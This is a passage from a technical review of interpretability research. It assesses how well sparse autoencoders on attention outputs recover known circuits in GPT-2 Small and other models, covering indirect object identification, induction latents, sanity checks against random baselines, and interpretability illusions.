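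Such groups can fit well without having a clear meaning. One latent in the output of name-mover 9.9 had an F1 of 0.95 for the single name Ashley. Another had an F1 of 0.86 for a group of 23 names. Twelve of them start with E, but the group also includes Jeremiah, Keith and Paige. Makelov and colleagues also describe what is apparently the same latent on web text. There it is active just before words that start with E, after earlier words with that letter, and it raises the logits of such words. If it is the same latent, it has as much to do with spelling as with names, which would be hard to guess from IOI prompts alone. They checked only a few latents on web text and describe the evidence that the labels generalise as anecdotal.

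### Latents and the roles of heads

Only some latents in the SAEs trained on general text are active on IOI prompts. The scoring labelled between 25 and 1,176 of these per site. The task-trained SAEs had similar kinds of labelled latents. Makelov and colleagues compared these kinds with the roles that Wang and colleagues had assigned to the attention heads.

| Heads | What the labelled latents mostly indicate | Role in the circuit |
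|---|---|---|
| Duplicate-token 0.1, 0.10 (outputs) | S name | find the first "John" and record its position |
| Duplicate-token 3.0 (output) | S name, but also position | same |
| Induction 5.5, 5.8 (outputs) | IO comes first | point to the first "John" |
| Induction 6.9 (output) | which name comes second | same |
| Induction 5.9 (output) | mixed, including position without regard to IO or S | same |
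| S-inhibition (values and outputs) | mainly particular S names, with some latents for Pos | pass on which name and position to avoid |
| Name-mover (queries) | Pos | avoid the repeated name |
| Name-mover (keys) | position, or name and position together | let the query find the right name |
| Name-mover (values) | current name | supply the name to copy |
| Name-mover (outputs) | IO name | copy the IO name |

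They conclude that the latents agree with the known role of every head. The name-movers are the clearest case. The latents in their keys are mostly for position and those in their values are mostly for names, as expected if these heads find "Mary" by position and then copy the name. In task-trained SAEs, the queries of head 10.0 also have latents for individual IO names, but few for S names. The supervised dictionary had revealed an unexpected effect of IO at the same site.

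The agreement is weaker at the start of the circuit. Duplicate-token heads should record a position, but the latents of the two heads in layer 0 almost all indicate the name. These labels may well be accurate, since a head that attends from one "John" to another will pick up "John". But in Wang and colleagues' patching experiments, the names in the outputs of the duplicate-token and induction heads hardly mattered for the answer. So a latent can have a high F1 for a variable that matters little at that site. Head 3.0 and the induction heads, which have latents for position, are better candidates for the source of the position signal.

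Comparing the numbers of latents also overstates the importance of names relative to position, because a dictionary needs up to 216 latents to cover the S names individually and only two to cover Pos. Most latents in the S-inhibition heads are name latents, although the position signal these heads carry has more than twice the effect of the name signal.

Head 7.3, an S-inhibition head, was the only head with a substantial number of latents for gender, which is not part of the published circuit. Makelov and colleagues don't test whether the model uses these latents for IOI.

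### Testing the labels with interventions

Since F1 only measures correlation, Makelov and colleagues also tested whether the latents with good labels in task-trained SAEs are the ones that matter for the task. First they removed all latents below a given F1 from a cross-section and checked whether the model could still do the task. Then they removed the latents above that F1 and compared the damage with the damage from mean ablation. At a threshold of 0.6, keeping only the well-labelled latents often preserved much of the performance, and removing them often destroyed much of it. This is encouraging, but a threshold of 0.6 is low enough to include latents that are active on every prompt, so some of the latents behind the result may have meaningless labels.

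Another experiment mixed latents from two prompts with different IO names at the name-mover outputs. Latents that scored above a threshold came from the new prompt, and the rest came from the original. With a threshold of 0.6, the model usually gave the new name, but it did so much less often at 0.7 and 0.8. The reverse experiment kept only the high-scoring latents from the original prompt and replaced all the others. The model still gave the original name with a threshold of 0.8.

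These results seem to conflict, because in both cases the high-scoring latents represent one name and the remaining latents the other. The rest of the model can explain the difference, since it runs on the original prompt in both experiments and probably makes the original name more likely, which makes the reverse experiment easier to pass. The drop at 0.7 and 0.8 is therefore more informative, and it suggests that latents that only loosely fit their labels carry much of the information about the name.

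### Three latents for the position signal

Wang and colleagues did not establish what the position signal encodes, but they expected it to be mostly the distance between the two Johns. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) instead describes it as a signal to avoid the first or second name in the sentence, depending on which is repeated.

Kissane and colleagues looked for the signal in layer 5, where three of the circuit's four induction heads are located and where their SAE had passed the splice test. They switched off one latent at a time at the second "John" and measured the change in logit difference. Hundreds of latents are active at that token on at least one prompt, but only three lowered the average logit difference by more than 0.2 when switched off.

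| Latent in layer 5 | Matters for | Apparently active on |
|---|---|---|
| 7515 and 27535 | BAB ("John and Mary ... John") | a repeated token that earlier came before "and" |
| 44256 | ABB ("Mary and John ... John") | a repeated token that earlier came after "and" |

The same three latents stood out when the researchers removed each latent's contribution only from the values of the S-inhibition heads. The circuit passes on the position signal through these values, so the latents have their effect in the expected place.

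The descriptions in the last column come from a quick look at the texts that activate each latent most. Other layers provide some support. The most important latent in layer 3 activates on repeated words that earlier came after "and" or "or". Its top examples include "satellite" and "clots", so it isn't limited to names. Two important latents in layer 6 activate on repeated words that earlier came before "and", and one of them is specific to names. In these layers, the researchers again picked the latents with the largest effect on the answer, without searching for ones related to "and".

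In *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs*, Ge, Zhu and colleagues (2024) studied IOI in GPT-2 Small at about the same time with a different method, which combines SAEs with a related kind of network for the MLPs. They also found latents related to "and", according to Kissane and colleagues.

Based on these latents, Kissane and colleagues hypothesized that the position signal depends only on whether the repeated name came before or after "and".

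### Checks without an SAE

They then tested the hypothesis by patching whole attention outputs, so the result doesn't depend on the SAE or on their interpretation of its latents. They ran the model on an altered prompt, took the attention outputs of layers 5 and 6 at the second "John", and patched them into the run on the original prompt. They measured how much of the logit difference survived, where 0% is the result of zero-ablating the same outputs.

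The first altered prompt used different names and added text at the start (such as "It was a nice day") and between the two occurrences of the repeated name. This changed the name's identity, its absolute position and the distance between its two occurrences, but not which side of "and" the repeated name was on. The patched model kept 93% of the logit difference.

The second altered prompt was identical to the original except that "alongside" replaced "and". This much smaller change left only about 43%.

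| If the signal encodes | Other names and distances | "Alongside" for "and" |
|---|---|---|
| the distance between the two Johns | large loss | little loss |
| first or second name | little loss | little loss |
| before or after "and" | little loss | large loss |
| Observed share kept | 93% | 43% |

The 93% result is strong evidence against the distance account, but it doesn't distinguish between the other two, because the altered prompts also keep the repeated name in first or second place. The case for "and" therefore depends on the second experiment. Replacements other than "alongside" also reduced the logit difference in that experiment. The share that survived was 68% for "plus", 47% for "with", 35% for a comma, 33% for "besides", and 29% for "including". The average over all six replacements, including "alongside", is about 42%.

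These numbers show that "and" matters a great deal, but not that the signal depends on it alone. If it did, almost nothing should remain after the replacement, yet 29% to 68% does. Part of this could be a weaker signal for first or second place. Part could also be unrelated to the order of the names, because zero ablation removes everything the two layers contribute at that token. A baseline that removed only the position signal would help separate these possibilities. "Plus" may do the least damage because it is closest in meaning to "and", which would suggest that the model tracks a broader class of joining words.

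Induction may also be a confound. In a BAB sentence, the word after the first "John" is "and". An induction head at the second "John" attends to this word and copies information from it. Replacing "and" therefore changes what the head copies, whether or not that information serves as the position signal. The two BAB latents might be ordinary induction latents that predict "and" as the next word, which the circuit then uses for another purpose. In an ABB sentence, the word after the first "John" is "went", so replacing "and" can affect the head's output only indirectly, through what earlier layers wrote. A large loss on ABB prompts would therefore be better evidence for the hypothesis than a large loss on BAB prompts, but the published figures are averages over both types.

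### From the signal to the name-movers' attention

Kissane and colleagues also followed the signal to where the model uses it. They studied one path, from the attention output of layer 5 through S-inhibition head 8.6 to the query of name-mover 9.9. If $M$ stands for the fixed weights along this path, its contribution to the attention score for a name is

$$x_{\text{attn}}^\top M\, x_{\text{resid}} \approx \sum_{i,j} f_i\, g_j\; d_i^\top M\, r_j .$$

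Here $x_{\text{attn}}$ is the attention output of layer 5 at the second "John", and $x_{\text{resid}}$ is the residual stream at the name that head 9.9 might attend to. Attention latent $i$ has strength $f_i$ and direction $d_i$, and latent $j$ from an SAE of the residual stream has strength $g_j$ and direction $r_j$. The approximation leaves out the bias and error terms. The split is of the same kind as the one for head 10.0, but it uses latents instead of supervised directions.

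For the residual stream they used SAEs trained by their co-author Joseph Bloom, with 24,576 latents each. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026), a more recent study of IOI in GPT-2 Small, describes these as the reference SAEs for the model. The approach avoids needing a dictionary for layer 8, where the attention SAE had failed the splice test, because it uses nothing from head 8.6 except its weights.

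The researchers looked at the score from the final "to" to the second name in the sentence. The important latents on the query side were the three from the ablation experiment and latent 3047, which also indicates a repeat that came after "and". The two important latents on the key side both appear to be active on names that follow "and". These eight query-key pairs explain 62% of the variance in the scores over 100 prompts. The terms that involve an error term together explain about 15%.

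The pairs have opposite effects in the two kinds of prompts:

| | Second name | Repeated name came | Effect on attention to the second name |
|---|---|---|---|
| ABB | John (S) | after "and" | lower |
| BAB | Mary (IO) | before "and" | higher |

In ABB prompts, head 8.6 reduces attention to the repeated name, as expected of an S-inhibition head. In BAB prompts, it instead increases attention to the IO name. Either change increases attention to "Mary" relative to "John", because the softmax depends only on differences between scores. But raising the score of "Mary" reduces attention to the other tokens, while lowering the score of "John" increases it.

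Wang and colleagues described these heads only as suppressing the repeated name, so the finding refines their account. It also fits the supervised dictionary, where Pos in the query interacted with Pos in the key at both names. However, the finding covers a single path and comes from splitting a score into terms rather than from an intervention. Kissane and colleagues don't report what happens to the answer if these pairs are removed, or whether the other S-inhibition heads work the same way.

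The same mechanism could explain a weakness that Wang and colleagues found but did not fully understand. They inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" between the two parts of the prompt, so that both names occurred twice. The average logit difference fell from 3.55 to 1.23, and the wrong name received the higher logit in 23% of cases. The S-inhibition heads now attended to the second "Mary" as well as the second "John". If one of these names came before "and" and the other after it, their signals should push attention in opposite directions. The signals should agree when the inserted sentence repeats "John" instead, and in that case the logit difference was 3.64. This fits the "and" account, but a signal for whether a name came first or second would produce the same result.

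### First name, or before "and"?

All three templates that Makelov and colleagues use begin with "Then", followed by two names joined by "and". The prompts in which the IO name comes first are therefore exactly those in which the repeated name follows "and", so a latent gets the same F1 for both descriptions. The supervised dictionary's directions for the two values of Pos are ambiguous in the same way, because each is an average over one of these sets of prompts. Testing on the third template can't distinguish the two descriptions either, since it also has "and" between the names.

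This does not invalidate the benchmark, because Pos is a real variable in these prompts and its name doesn't affect whether edits of it match the true patch. The name matters for predictions about other sentences. A researcher who calls the variable "first or second name" would expect the circuit to work just as well with "alongside", but the patching results suggest that it wouldn't.

It also reverses the ranking of SAEs from the control test. SAEs trained on IOI prompts allow much better edits, but in the prompts of Makelov and colleagues the order of the names never varies independently of "and", so the difference could not show up in that training data. Kissane and colleagues used SAEs trained on general text, where words occur before and after "and" in many contexts. The hypothesis came from the texts that activated the latents of these SAEs.

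Researchers can therefore use a dictionary to correct the circuit they are testing it against. The reasoning could become circular, because researchers who revised the circuit whenever it disagreed with the latents could count every failure of the dictionary as a discovery. Kissane and colleagues avoided this by testing their hypothesis on the full attention outputs. If replacing "and" had made no difference, the sensible conclusion would have been that they had misread the latents.

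One group ran all the interventions described here, on one model, and neither of the two patching experiments uses prompts for which the competing accounts predict different results. Such prompts are easy to write. In "After Mary met John and his dog, John gave a drink to", the repeated name is the second name in the sentence but comes before "and". Patching the outputs of layers 5 and 6 from this prompt into ordinary ABB and BAB prompts would distinguish the accounts. The patched outputs should act like those from a BAB prompt if the signal depends on the name's position relative to "and", and like those from an ABB prompt if it depends on the order of the names.

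## Testing a dictionary against induction

For indirect object identification, an experimenter can list the few hundred names and two name orders that a dictionary should represent. Induction works for any tokens, so it has no such short list. Researchers therefore look for a family of latents, each of which means "X comes next because it followed this token before" for a particular X.

In a text of the form A X ... A, an induction latent should be active on the second A, whatever A is, and should raise the logit of X. A known induction head should write the latent, using information from the earlier X.

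### Tracing a latent to heads and tokens

Kissane and colleagues trace the origin of a latent in two ways. One uses only the SAE's weights. If $d_{j,h}$ is head $h$'s slice of the direction of latent $j$, the head's share of the latent is

$$s_{j,h} = \frac{\lVert d_{j,h} \rVert_2}{\sum_{h'} \lVert d_{j,h'} \rVert_2} .$$

The other method, direct feature attribution, uses the activations on a particular text. Write $w_{j,h}$ for head $h$'s slice of row $j$ of the encoder matrix. Before the ReLU, and without the bias terms, the strength of latent $j$ at token $i$ is

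$$\sum_h w_{j,h}^\top z_i^h = \sum_h \sum_{s \le i} A_{is}^h \; w_{j,h}^\top v_s^h .$$

Each term on the right is the contribution of an earlier token $s$ through head $h$. Summing over tokens gives each head's contribution, and summing over heads gives each token's. The ReLU leaves the strength of an active latent unchanged, so the split is exact, although it takes the attention weights $A_{is}^h$ as given.

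To summarize each head's contributions across many texts, the researchers square them, add up the squares, and divide by the total for all heads. They call the result the fraction of variance explained. Squaring increases the largest contributor's share. If one head in a layer of eight contributed ten times as much as each of the others, it would explain 93% of the variance but make up only 59% of the plain sum.

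The two methods can disagree. *Sparse Autoencoders Work on Attention Layer Outputs* (Kissane, Krzyzanowski et al., 2024) describes a latent for questions that start with "Which". One head matters for this latent according to the activations but not according to the decoder weights, and Kissane and colleagues couldn't fully explain why.

### The "board" latent

The same work contains the most thorough test of a single induction latent. The test used GELU-2L, a two-layer model, and an SAE with 16,384 latents for the second layer's attention outputs. The latent was active on repeated tokens and raised the logit of "board".

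The researchers wrote a simple rule that marks every case of "board" induction in a text and compared it with the latent. Strong activations almost always coincided with the pattern. Many weak ones didn't, though most of the latent's total activation came from cases of "board" induction. Over a million tokens, the correlation between the latent and the rule was only 0.50, partly because the rule gives only a yes or no and misses inexact repetitions to which the latent responds. The researchers also suspect that the dictionary is too small, so that features without their own latent show up as weak activations of others.

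They also found 68 places in the million tokens where the pattern was present but the latent was inactive. They checked all 68 by hand and concluded that "board" was clearly not the right prediction there, often because induction favoured another token more strongly. Dividing 68 by a million wouldn't give a miss rate, because "board" induction is rare and most of the tokens offered no opportunity for a miss.

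On random repeated text, the latent was active only where "board" came next, which suggests that it does not respond to induction in general. The researchers also tested another simpler explanation, that the latent is active whenever the model expects "board". They wrote a sentence about a student who runs her fingernails down a chalkboard and cut it off after "chalk". The model confidently predicted "board", but the latent stayed inactive. It became active when they mentioned a chalkboard earlier in the sentence.

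Removing the latent increased the model's loss, and 82% of the increase fell on tokens where "board" was the correct continuation. The latent's origin also fits the circuit:

| Prediction from the circuit | Result |
|---|---|
| An induction head writes the latent | Head 1.6 explains 94% of the variance |
| The information comes from the earlier "board" | "Board" tokens explain most of the variance, and over 99.9% for activations above 5 |
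| The head attends to the earlier "board" | Head 1.6 attends mostly to "board" when the latent is active |
| A previous-token head in the first layer is necessary | Patching shows that the latent needs the output of head 0.2 |

The researchers used attention on repeated random tokens, rather than the SAE, to confirm that 1.6 is an induction head. The last result is the least certain, because they patched only one example and didn't work out the rest of the circuit in the first layer.

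### From one latent to a family

The "board" latent might be a lucky find, so the researchers searched the same SAE for others like it. They selected all 586 latents (about 5% of the live ones) for which head 1.6 had a share $s_{j,h}$ of at least 0.6.

To test how these latents behave, they found the token B whose logit rises most for each latent, and sampled 200 texts containing that token. The first time a pair A B occurs, the latent should be inactive on A, because there is nothing to copy yet. When the pair occurs again, the latent should be active on A. A latent passed if it behaved as expected more than 60% of the time.

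Of the 586 latents, 450 passed (77%). In a control group of 500 latents for which head 1.6 had a share below 0.1, only three passed. This is good evidence that the weights identify induction latents, since the selection used no information about when the latents are active. The test doesn't cover shares between 0.1 and 0.6. The researchers call the method crude and expect both false positives and false negatives.

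They also mean-ablated head 1.6, which switched off 443 of the 450 latents. This was partly to be expected, because they had selected the latents for their dependence on that head.

Head 1.6 does more than induction. Some latents that depend on it predict punctuation, underscores or variable names in code, and they failed the induction check. On the tokens where the variable-name latent was active, ablating 1.6 raised the average loss from 0.26 to 0.77, while ablating another head had almost no effect. The researchers conclude that the head performs several unrelated functions. But the check uses only the token that a latent promotes most, so a latent that copies many different variable names would also fail it.

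None of these experiments is an edit test like those for names. Nobody appears to have swapped the "board" latent for another token's latent and compared the result with a true patch. The experiments with stories about animals and sports come closest, but their edits changed the residual stream.

### One latent per token

A complete family would need one latent per token, and GELU-2L's vocabulary has about 50,000 tokens. The 450 latents cover less than 1% of them. Even if the SAE used all 16,384 of its latents for induction, it would cover less than a third. *Attention SAEs Scale to GPT-2 Small* (2024) reports induction latents in that model too, but Kissane and colleagues' largest SAEs for it have 49,152 latents, slightly fewer than its 50,257 tokens, and those latents also have to cover everything else the layer does.

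If an SAE has no latent for a rare token, several other latents may still represent the token together, or it may remain in the error term. Training provides little incentive to learn a latent that would almost never be active. A fair test of coverage would therefore weight tokens by how often induction predicts them and separately check whether the reconstruction preserves the rare ones.

The size of the family may also reflect the dictionary more than the model. An induction head copies many tokens with one set of weights. Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) argue in *HeadVis* that dictionaries whose latents each write in only one direction have to split this copying across many latents, though it might be better understood as a single behaviour.

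In *Progress on Attention*, Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues found a similar result with multi-token transcoders. Each latent in these dictionaries has a learned attention pattern, which is a weighted mix of the patterns of the model's heads. In an 18-layer model, the induction latents relied mainly on known induction heads, and many had nearly identical mixes, so they differed only in what they copied. Clusters of latents varied smoothly in size, with no obvious point at which a group becomes one behaviour. The researchers had expected many small clusters for simple behaviours and a few large ones for copying.

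### Two induction heads in one layer

A dictionary would be more useful if it also revealed something new about known heads. GPT-2 Small has several induction heads, which look redundant. Kissane and colleagues compared two of them, 5.1 and 5.5, by inspecting the ten latents most strongly associated with each.

The latents of head 5.1 seemed to need a longer match than those of 5.5. For example, both heads have a latent that predicts a hyphen by induction. In the texts that activate 5.5's latent most, usually only the current token matches an earlier one, whereas in those for 5.1, several tokens in a row match. The researchers call the latter long-prefix induction, in which the model predicts C after A B C ... A B.

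They then tested the difference without the SAE. On random text with repeated sequences, they measured how much attention each head gives to the token that induction predicts. With one matching token, the average was below 0.3 for head 5.1 and about 0.7 for 5.5. With two or more, the average for 5.1 rose above 0.7. The direct effect of 5.1 on the logit of the correct token also rose sharply with longer matches, while the effect of 5.5 stayed about the same.

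The result also holds on ordinary text. The researchers took real examples with long matches and replaced the earlier of the last two matching tokens with a random one, so that only the current token still matched. The average attention from head 5.1 to the predicted token fell from 0.55 to 0.05, while the average from head 5.5 was still 0.43.

This may explain why head 5.5 is in the IOI circuit and 5.1 isn't. In the sentence about Mary and John, "and" precedes the first "John" and a comma precedes the second, so only the name itself matches.

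Ge and colleagues used their own SAEs to find an induction latent in GPT-2 Small. In a text that contains "video in WebM" twice, the latent is active on the second "Web" and predicts "M". Most of its activation comes through head 5.1 from latents at the first "M" that represent "M" or a single capital letter. The example fits the long-prefix account, because "in" precedes "Web" both times.

### Known roles among all 144 heads

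When Kissane and colleagues inspected all 144 heads in GPT-2 Small, they also found most of the head types known from earlier work, including induction, previous-token and duplicate-token heads, and successor heads, which continue sequences such as numbers or dates. The person who labelled them mostly didn't know which heads others had already studied, so the agreement with earlier work is more convincing.

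The agreement is less complete for the heads of the IOI circuit:

| Head | Role in the IOI circuit | What its top latents mostly indicate |
|---|---|---|
| 3.0 | Duplicate-token | Repeated tokens (8 of 10) |
| 4.11 | Previous-token | The previous token (all 10) |
| 5.5, 6.9 | Induction | Induction |
| 9.9 | Name-mover | Copying, usually of names |
| 0.1 | Duplicate-token | The word "of" (6 of 10) |
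| 7.9 | S-inhibition | Phrases of reasoning, such as "just because" |

The last two rows don't show that the SAEs missed these heads' roles in the circuit. The researchers looked at only ten latents per head, ranked by decoder weights, and a role in IOI may be a small part of what a head does on general text. Makelov and colleagues, who looked only at IOI prompts, did find latents for the repeated name in head 0.1. The inspection is therefore better at finding a head's main role than at ruling out others. It also misses roles that several heads share, because it picks latents that depend mostly on one head.

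### How the match works

The latents discussed so far, except some that Ge and colleagues used, describe what a head writes but not how it finds the right token. The "board" latent would look the same if the model used the alternative algorithm based on position embeddings, because the head would still attend to "board" and copy it. To tell the two algorithms apart, researchers have to look at the queries and keys.

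For the "WebM" example, Ge and colleagues split the attention score of head 5.1 into contributions from pairs of latents. The largest contributions came from a latent for "Web" at the second "Web" and a latent for "the previous token is Web" at the first "M". The second latent came mainly through head 2.2, a previous-token head. For this one text, latents thus cover the whole induction circuit, from the previous-token head to the prediction of "M".

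*Experiments with Sparse Autoencoders on Attention Heads* instead trains SAEs directly on the queries and keys of an induction head in a small two-layer model without MLPs. The query latents typically mean "I am X" and the key latents "I follow X", where X is a token or a group of related tokens. The K-composition account predicts this match.

The author tested one of the key latents on a text about Mr and Mrs Dursley, whose name the model splits into " D", "urs" and "ley". After a later "Mr D", the model should predict "urs".

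| Queries and keys | Probability of "urs" |
|---|---|
| Original | 0.89 |
| Reconstructed by the SAEs | 0.88 |
| Reconstructed without the latent "I follow D" | 0.008 |
| Reconstructed with only that key latent | 0.78 |

On repeated random tokens, removing the latent also harmed induction on "D" much more than on other tokens. The dictionary for the keys had only 215 live latents, yet the model could still do induction on random tokens with the reconstructed queries and keys. Apparently, combinations of latents for groups of tokens identify a token well enough that matching queries to keys doesn't require a latent for every token, at least in this small model.

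The results for GPT-2 Small were weaker. With reconstructed queries and keys, head 5.1 gave "urs" an attention weight of 0.13, compared with 0.63 originally. The author had trouble training good SAEs on this model and found no clear difference between its induction heads. The latents may also be too simple for this head, since "I follow X" describes a match of one token and 5.1 normally needs more. (The tokens before " D" are "Mrs" and "Mr", which aren't identical, so 5.1 may accept a similar token in place of an exact match.)

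*Decomposing the QK circuit with bilinear sparse dictionary* (2024) describes dictionaries trained to reproduce the attention pattern instead of the queries and keys. Much of the variation in queries and keys has almost no effect on attention, because it only changes scores that the softmax reduces to nearly zero. In three layers of GPT-2 Small, the researchers could discard more than 99.9% of about 69 million possible combinations of query latent, key latent and head and still reproduce the pattern accurately. One of these layers contains induction head 6.9, but the tests on known circuits used only heads that attend to names.

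Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting Rule-Based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers*, describe latents with explicit rules instead of interpreting them by the usual method of reading example texts. One simple rule is that a latent is active on "then" if "If" occurred earlier. About 100 such rules describe most latents of GPT-2 Small's heads fairly well, although the fit is worse in later layers.

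Induction is hard to express this way because the method assumes that a single input latent both attracts the head's attention and supplies the content to copy. Induction uses two. For "chalkboard", the latent for "I follow chalk" attracts the attention and the latent for "board" supplies the content. A full description would also need a rule for every token that can precede "board". Friedman and colleagues leave such combinations across layers to future work. They also identify absence rules, in which another token draws attention away and keeps a latent inactive. Many of the 68 cases that the "board" latent missed may work like this, since induction favoured a different token.

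### Induction in larger models

In larger models, matches often depend on meaning or sound. Jermyn and colleagues trained paired query and key latents to reproduce attention patterns and found that about 1,000 induction latents accounted for nearly all of the reconstruction, however many latents they allowed. Some matched any surname, and others matched words for directions. But the reconstructed patterns weren't very accurate, and the researchers don't know whether the small number reflects the model or a problem with their method.

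Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, intervened on the match itself in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Their prompt mentions Aunt Sally and later ends on another "Aunt", which the model completes with "Sally". The heads that copy the name attend to "Sally" partly because of latents that represent the name of an aunt or uncle. The researchers removed these latents only from the keys at "Sally", in about 3 to 10% of the model's heads. The model then stopped using induction and predicted common names for aunts. The researchers had to change that many heads because other heads compensated. When they held the attention of all other heads fixed, they needed to change fewer than half as many.

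This is stronger evidence about the match than a list of latent pairs, but it comes from SAEs of the residual stream, so it doesn't test a dictionary of attention outputs. He and colleagues also report finer-grained induction units, found using their low-rank replacement for attention. Neuronpedia, a website for exploring latents, now lists the query and key latents behind such units in Qwen3-1.7B.

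Luger and colleagues found a head in Claude 3.5 Haiku that performs induction on rhymes. At "gleam", it attends to the line break after "dream". The main query-side latent represents the vowel sound at the end of a line, and the main key-side latent represents a line break after that sound. As in literal induction, the head predicts the token it attends to, which here is a line break. A dictionary of the head's outputs could therefore use the same latent for a rhyme and an exact repetition, in which case only the queries and keys would distinguish them.

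## Checking the test itself

A dictionary can score well for reasons unrelated to the model's variables. Separate controls test whether an SAE with random directions scores just as well, whether an edit works through a route that the model never uses, and whether the reference circuit is wrong.

### Would a random dictionary pass?

Makelov and colleagues also ran their control test on an SAE whose decoder directions stayed at their random starting values. The encoder could still learn when and how strongly to activate each latent, so only the directions were untrained. This SAE's edits were significantly worse than those of the other task-trained SAEs, so the directions those SAEs learned matter for control.

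Limiting the number of changes makes the test hard to pass by luck. Among 1,024 random directions in the 64 dimensions of a head's output, the closest to the direction for "Mary" typically has a cosine similarity of about 0.4 with it, which accounts for only 16% of its squared length. Swapping two such latents changes very little. Random directions do better when more changes are allowed, because several of them can add up to roughly the right vector.

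An SAE that does no better than this control fails the test, and the standard SAEs trained on general text only matched it. However, the control's encoder was trained on IOI prompts. A fairer control for those SAEs would keep the decoder frozen but train the rest on general text.

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, ran a much broader set of controls. They began with synthetic activations whose true features they knew, building each one from about 20 of 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space. They then trained four types of SAE on these activations, each with 3,200 latents and a target of 20 active at once to match the data.

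When all features were equally common, three of the four SAE types (BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka) explained 67 to 73% of the variance but recovered almost none of the features. In the BatchTopK SAE, only three of the 3,200 features had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with any latent. The TopK SAE recovered 99.9% of the 3,200 features.

A dictionary can reconstruct activations well even if its directions are wrong. Among 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, the closest one to any given activation has a cosine similarity of about 0.34 with it, so fitting that direction removes about 12% of the activation's squared length. Choosing 20 directions one after another, each to fit what is left, can remove most of the squared length.

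Real features differ greatly in how often they occur, so the researchers repeated the experiment with a few common features and many rare ones. All four types now explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the features and the others 7 to 9%, almost all of them among the most common. TopK again performed best on a separate synthetic benchmark with correlated features.

### Frozen baselines on real activations

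For real models, Korznikov and colleagues compared trained SAEs with three baselines. The first has a frozen random decoder, like the control of Makelov and colleagues. The second has a frozen random encoder, so only the activation thresholds and the decoder can learn. The third has a "soft-frozen" decoder, in which each direction can move but must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point. The researchers added the third baseline after noticing that a JumpReLU SAE explained 80% of the variance after 5% of its training, compared with 86% at the end, while most of its directions had barely moved.

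These are the results for BatchTopK SAEs with 160 active latents, in layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B:

| | Variance explained | Finding a concept with one latent | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

Automated interpretability scores were also close, at 0.90 for the trained SAE and 0.88 for the soft-frozen one. For these scores, one language model describes a latent from example texts, and a second uses the description to predict which other texts activate the latent. The researchers conclude that current metrics are not enough to confirm that an SAE has learned meaningful features.

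This is convincing for labels and probes, because with 73,728 latents, some will match almost any concept by chance. The evidence on causal editing is weaker than the headline comparison suggests, because the baseline that matches the trained SAE is the soft-frozen one, which isn't very random. A direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can still have a similarity of 0.6 to a feature perpendicular to that point. In Gemma's 2,304 dimensions, two random directions typically have a similarity of only about 0.02, so almost every feature is nearly perpendicular to a random starting point. A soft-frozen latent can therefore align much more closely with a feature than a random direction would. Even when latents must keep a similarity of at least 0.95 to their starting points, they can reach 0.31 with a feature, and the editing score dropped only to 0.68.

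Even an edit that does nothing scores about 0.5 on the editing test. The test replaces some latents in a statement about Paris with their values for Tokyo, for example, and checks whether the model changes the country but not the language. The score averages how often the target attribute changes and how often the others stay the same. An edit that does nothing fails completely on the first measure and succeeds completely on the second. One frozen SAE in Llama-3-8B explained none of the variance and still scored 0.485.

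The frozen decoder in the table gains only about a quarter as much over 0.5 as the trained SAE does. In the other two layers tested (layer 19 of Gemma-2-2B and layer 16 of Llama-3-8B), even the trained SAEs scored 0.51 to 0.53. The baselines come close to them there mainly because the trained SAEs barely exceed 0.5.

Across both models, the trained SAEs were significantly better in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, 21 of 30 comparisons of probing, and 20 of 30 comparisons of editing. Each comparison used only three training runs per variant, so the comparisons that found no significant difference are weak evidence that the variants are equally good.

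These experiments on real models all used the residual stream, so none tests attention outputs directly. The synthetic result is the most applicable to attention outputs because it concerns sparse reconstruction in general. It is another reason not to treat a good splice test result as evidence about individual latents. The interpretability result is a reason for caution about labels. Kissane and colleagues' survey of all 144 heads in GPT-2 Small relies on people finding latents interpretable. It would be useful to repeat part of the survey with both the original dictionary and a frozen one, without telling the labeller which dictionary each latent came from.

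The editing result applies least here. That test trains a mask to choose which latents to replace and doesn't limit it to two, so random directions can combine in many more ways. For attention outputs and small edits, the frozen control of Makelov and colleagues is more relevant evidence, and the trained SAEs passed it. But TopK's success on synthetic data is weak evidence here, because on real activations its frozen versions were also competitive with the trained one.

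### Effects through a dormant pathway

An intervention can produce the right answer even if it changes something the model doesn't normally use. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* calls this an interpretability illusion and explains it with a tiny network. The network turns a number $x$ into three hidden units, $(x, 0, x)$, and computes its output as

$$y = 0 \cdot h_1 + 2 \cdot h_2 + 1 \cdot h_3 = x .$$

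The first unit varies with the input but has no effect on the output, and the second could affect the output but is always zero, so only the third passes the number on.

Suppose an experimenter runs the network on 1 and patches in information from a run on 5. The difference between the two hidden states is $(4, 0, 4)$. Patching along $(1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$ keeps only the part of this difference in that direction, which is $(2, 2, 0)$.

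| Patch from 5 into 1 | Hidden units | Output |
|---|---|---|
| None | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| All three units | (5, 0, 5) | 5 |
| Third unit only | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| Second unit only | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Along (1, 1, 0) | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |

The last patch gives the right output even though the third unit still contains the old number. It works because variation in the first unit activates the second, which is never active in a normal run.

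The same researchers found a similar case in IOI. They used distributed alignment search to train a direction in the layer 8 MLP for the order of the names. This MLP sits between the S-inhibition heads and the name-movers but contributes little to the task. They measured the percentage of the logit difference that each patch removed, where 100% means that the two names' logits no longer differ.

| Patch at the final "to" | MLP, layer 8 | Residual stream after layer 8 |
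|---|---|---|
| Trained direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| Only the part of it that later components can read | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| Whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |

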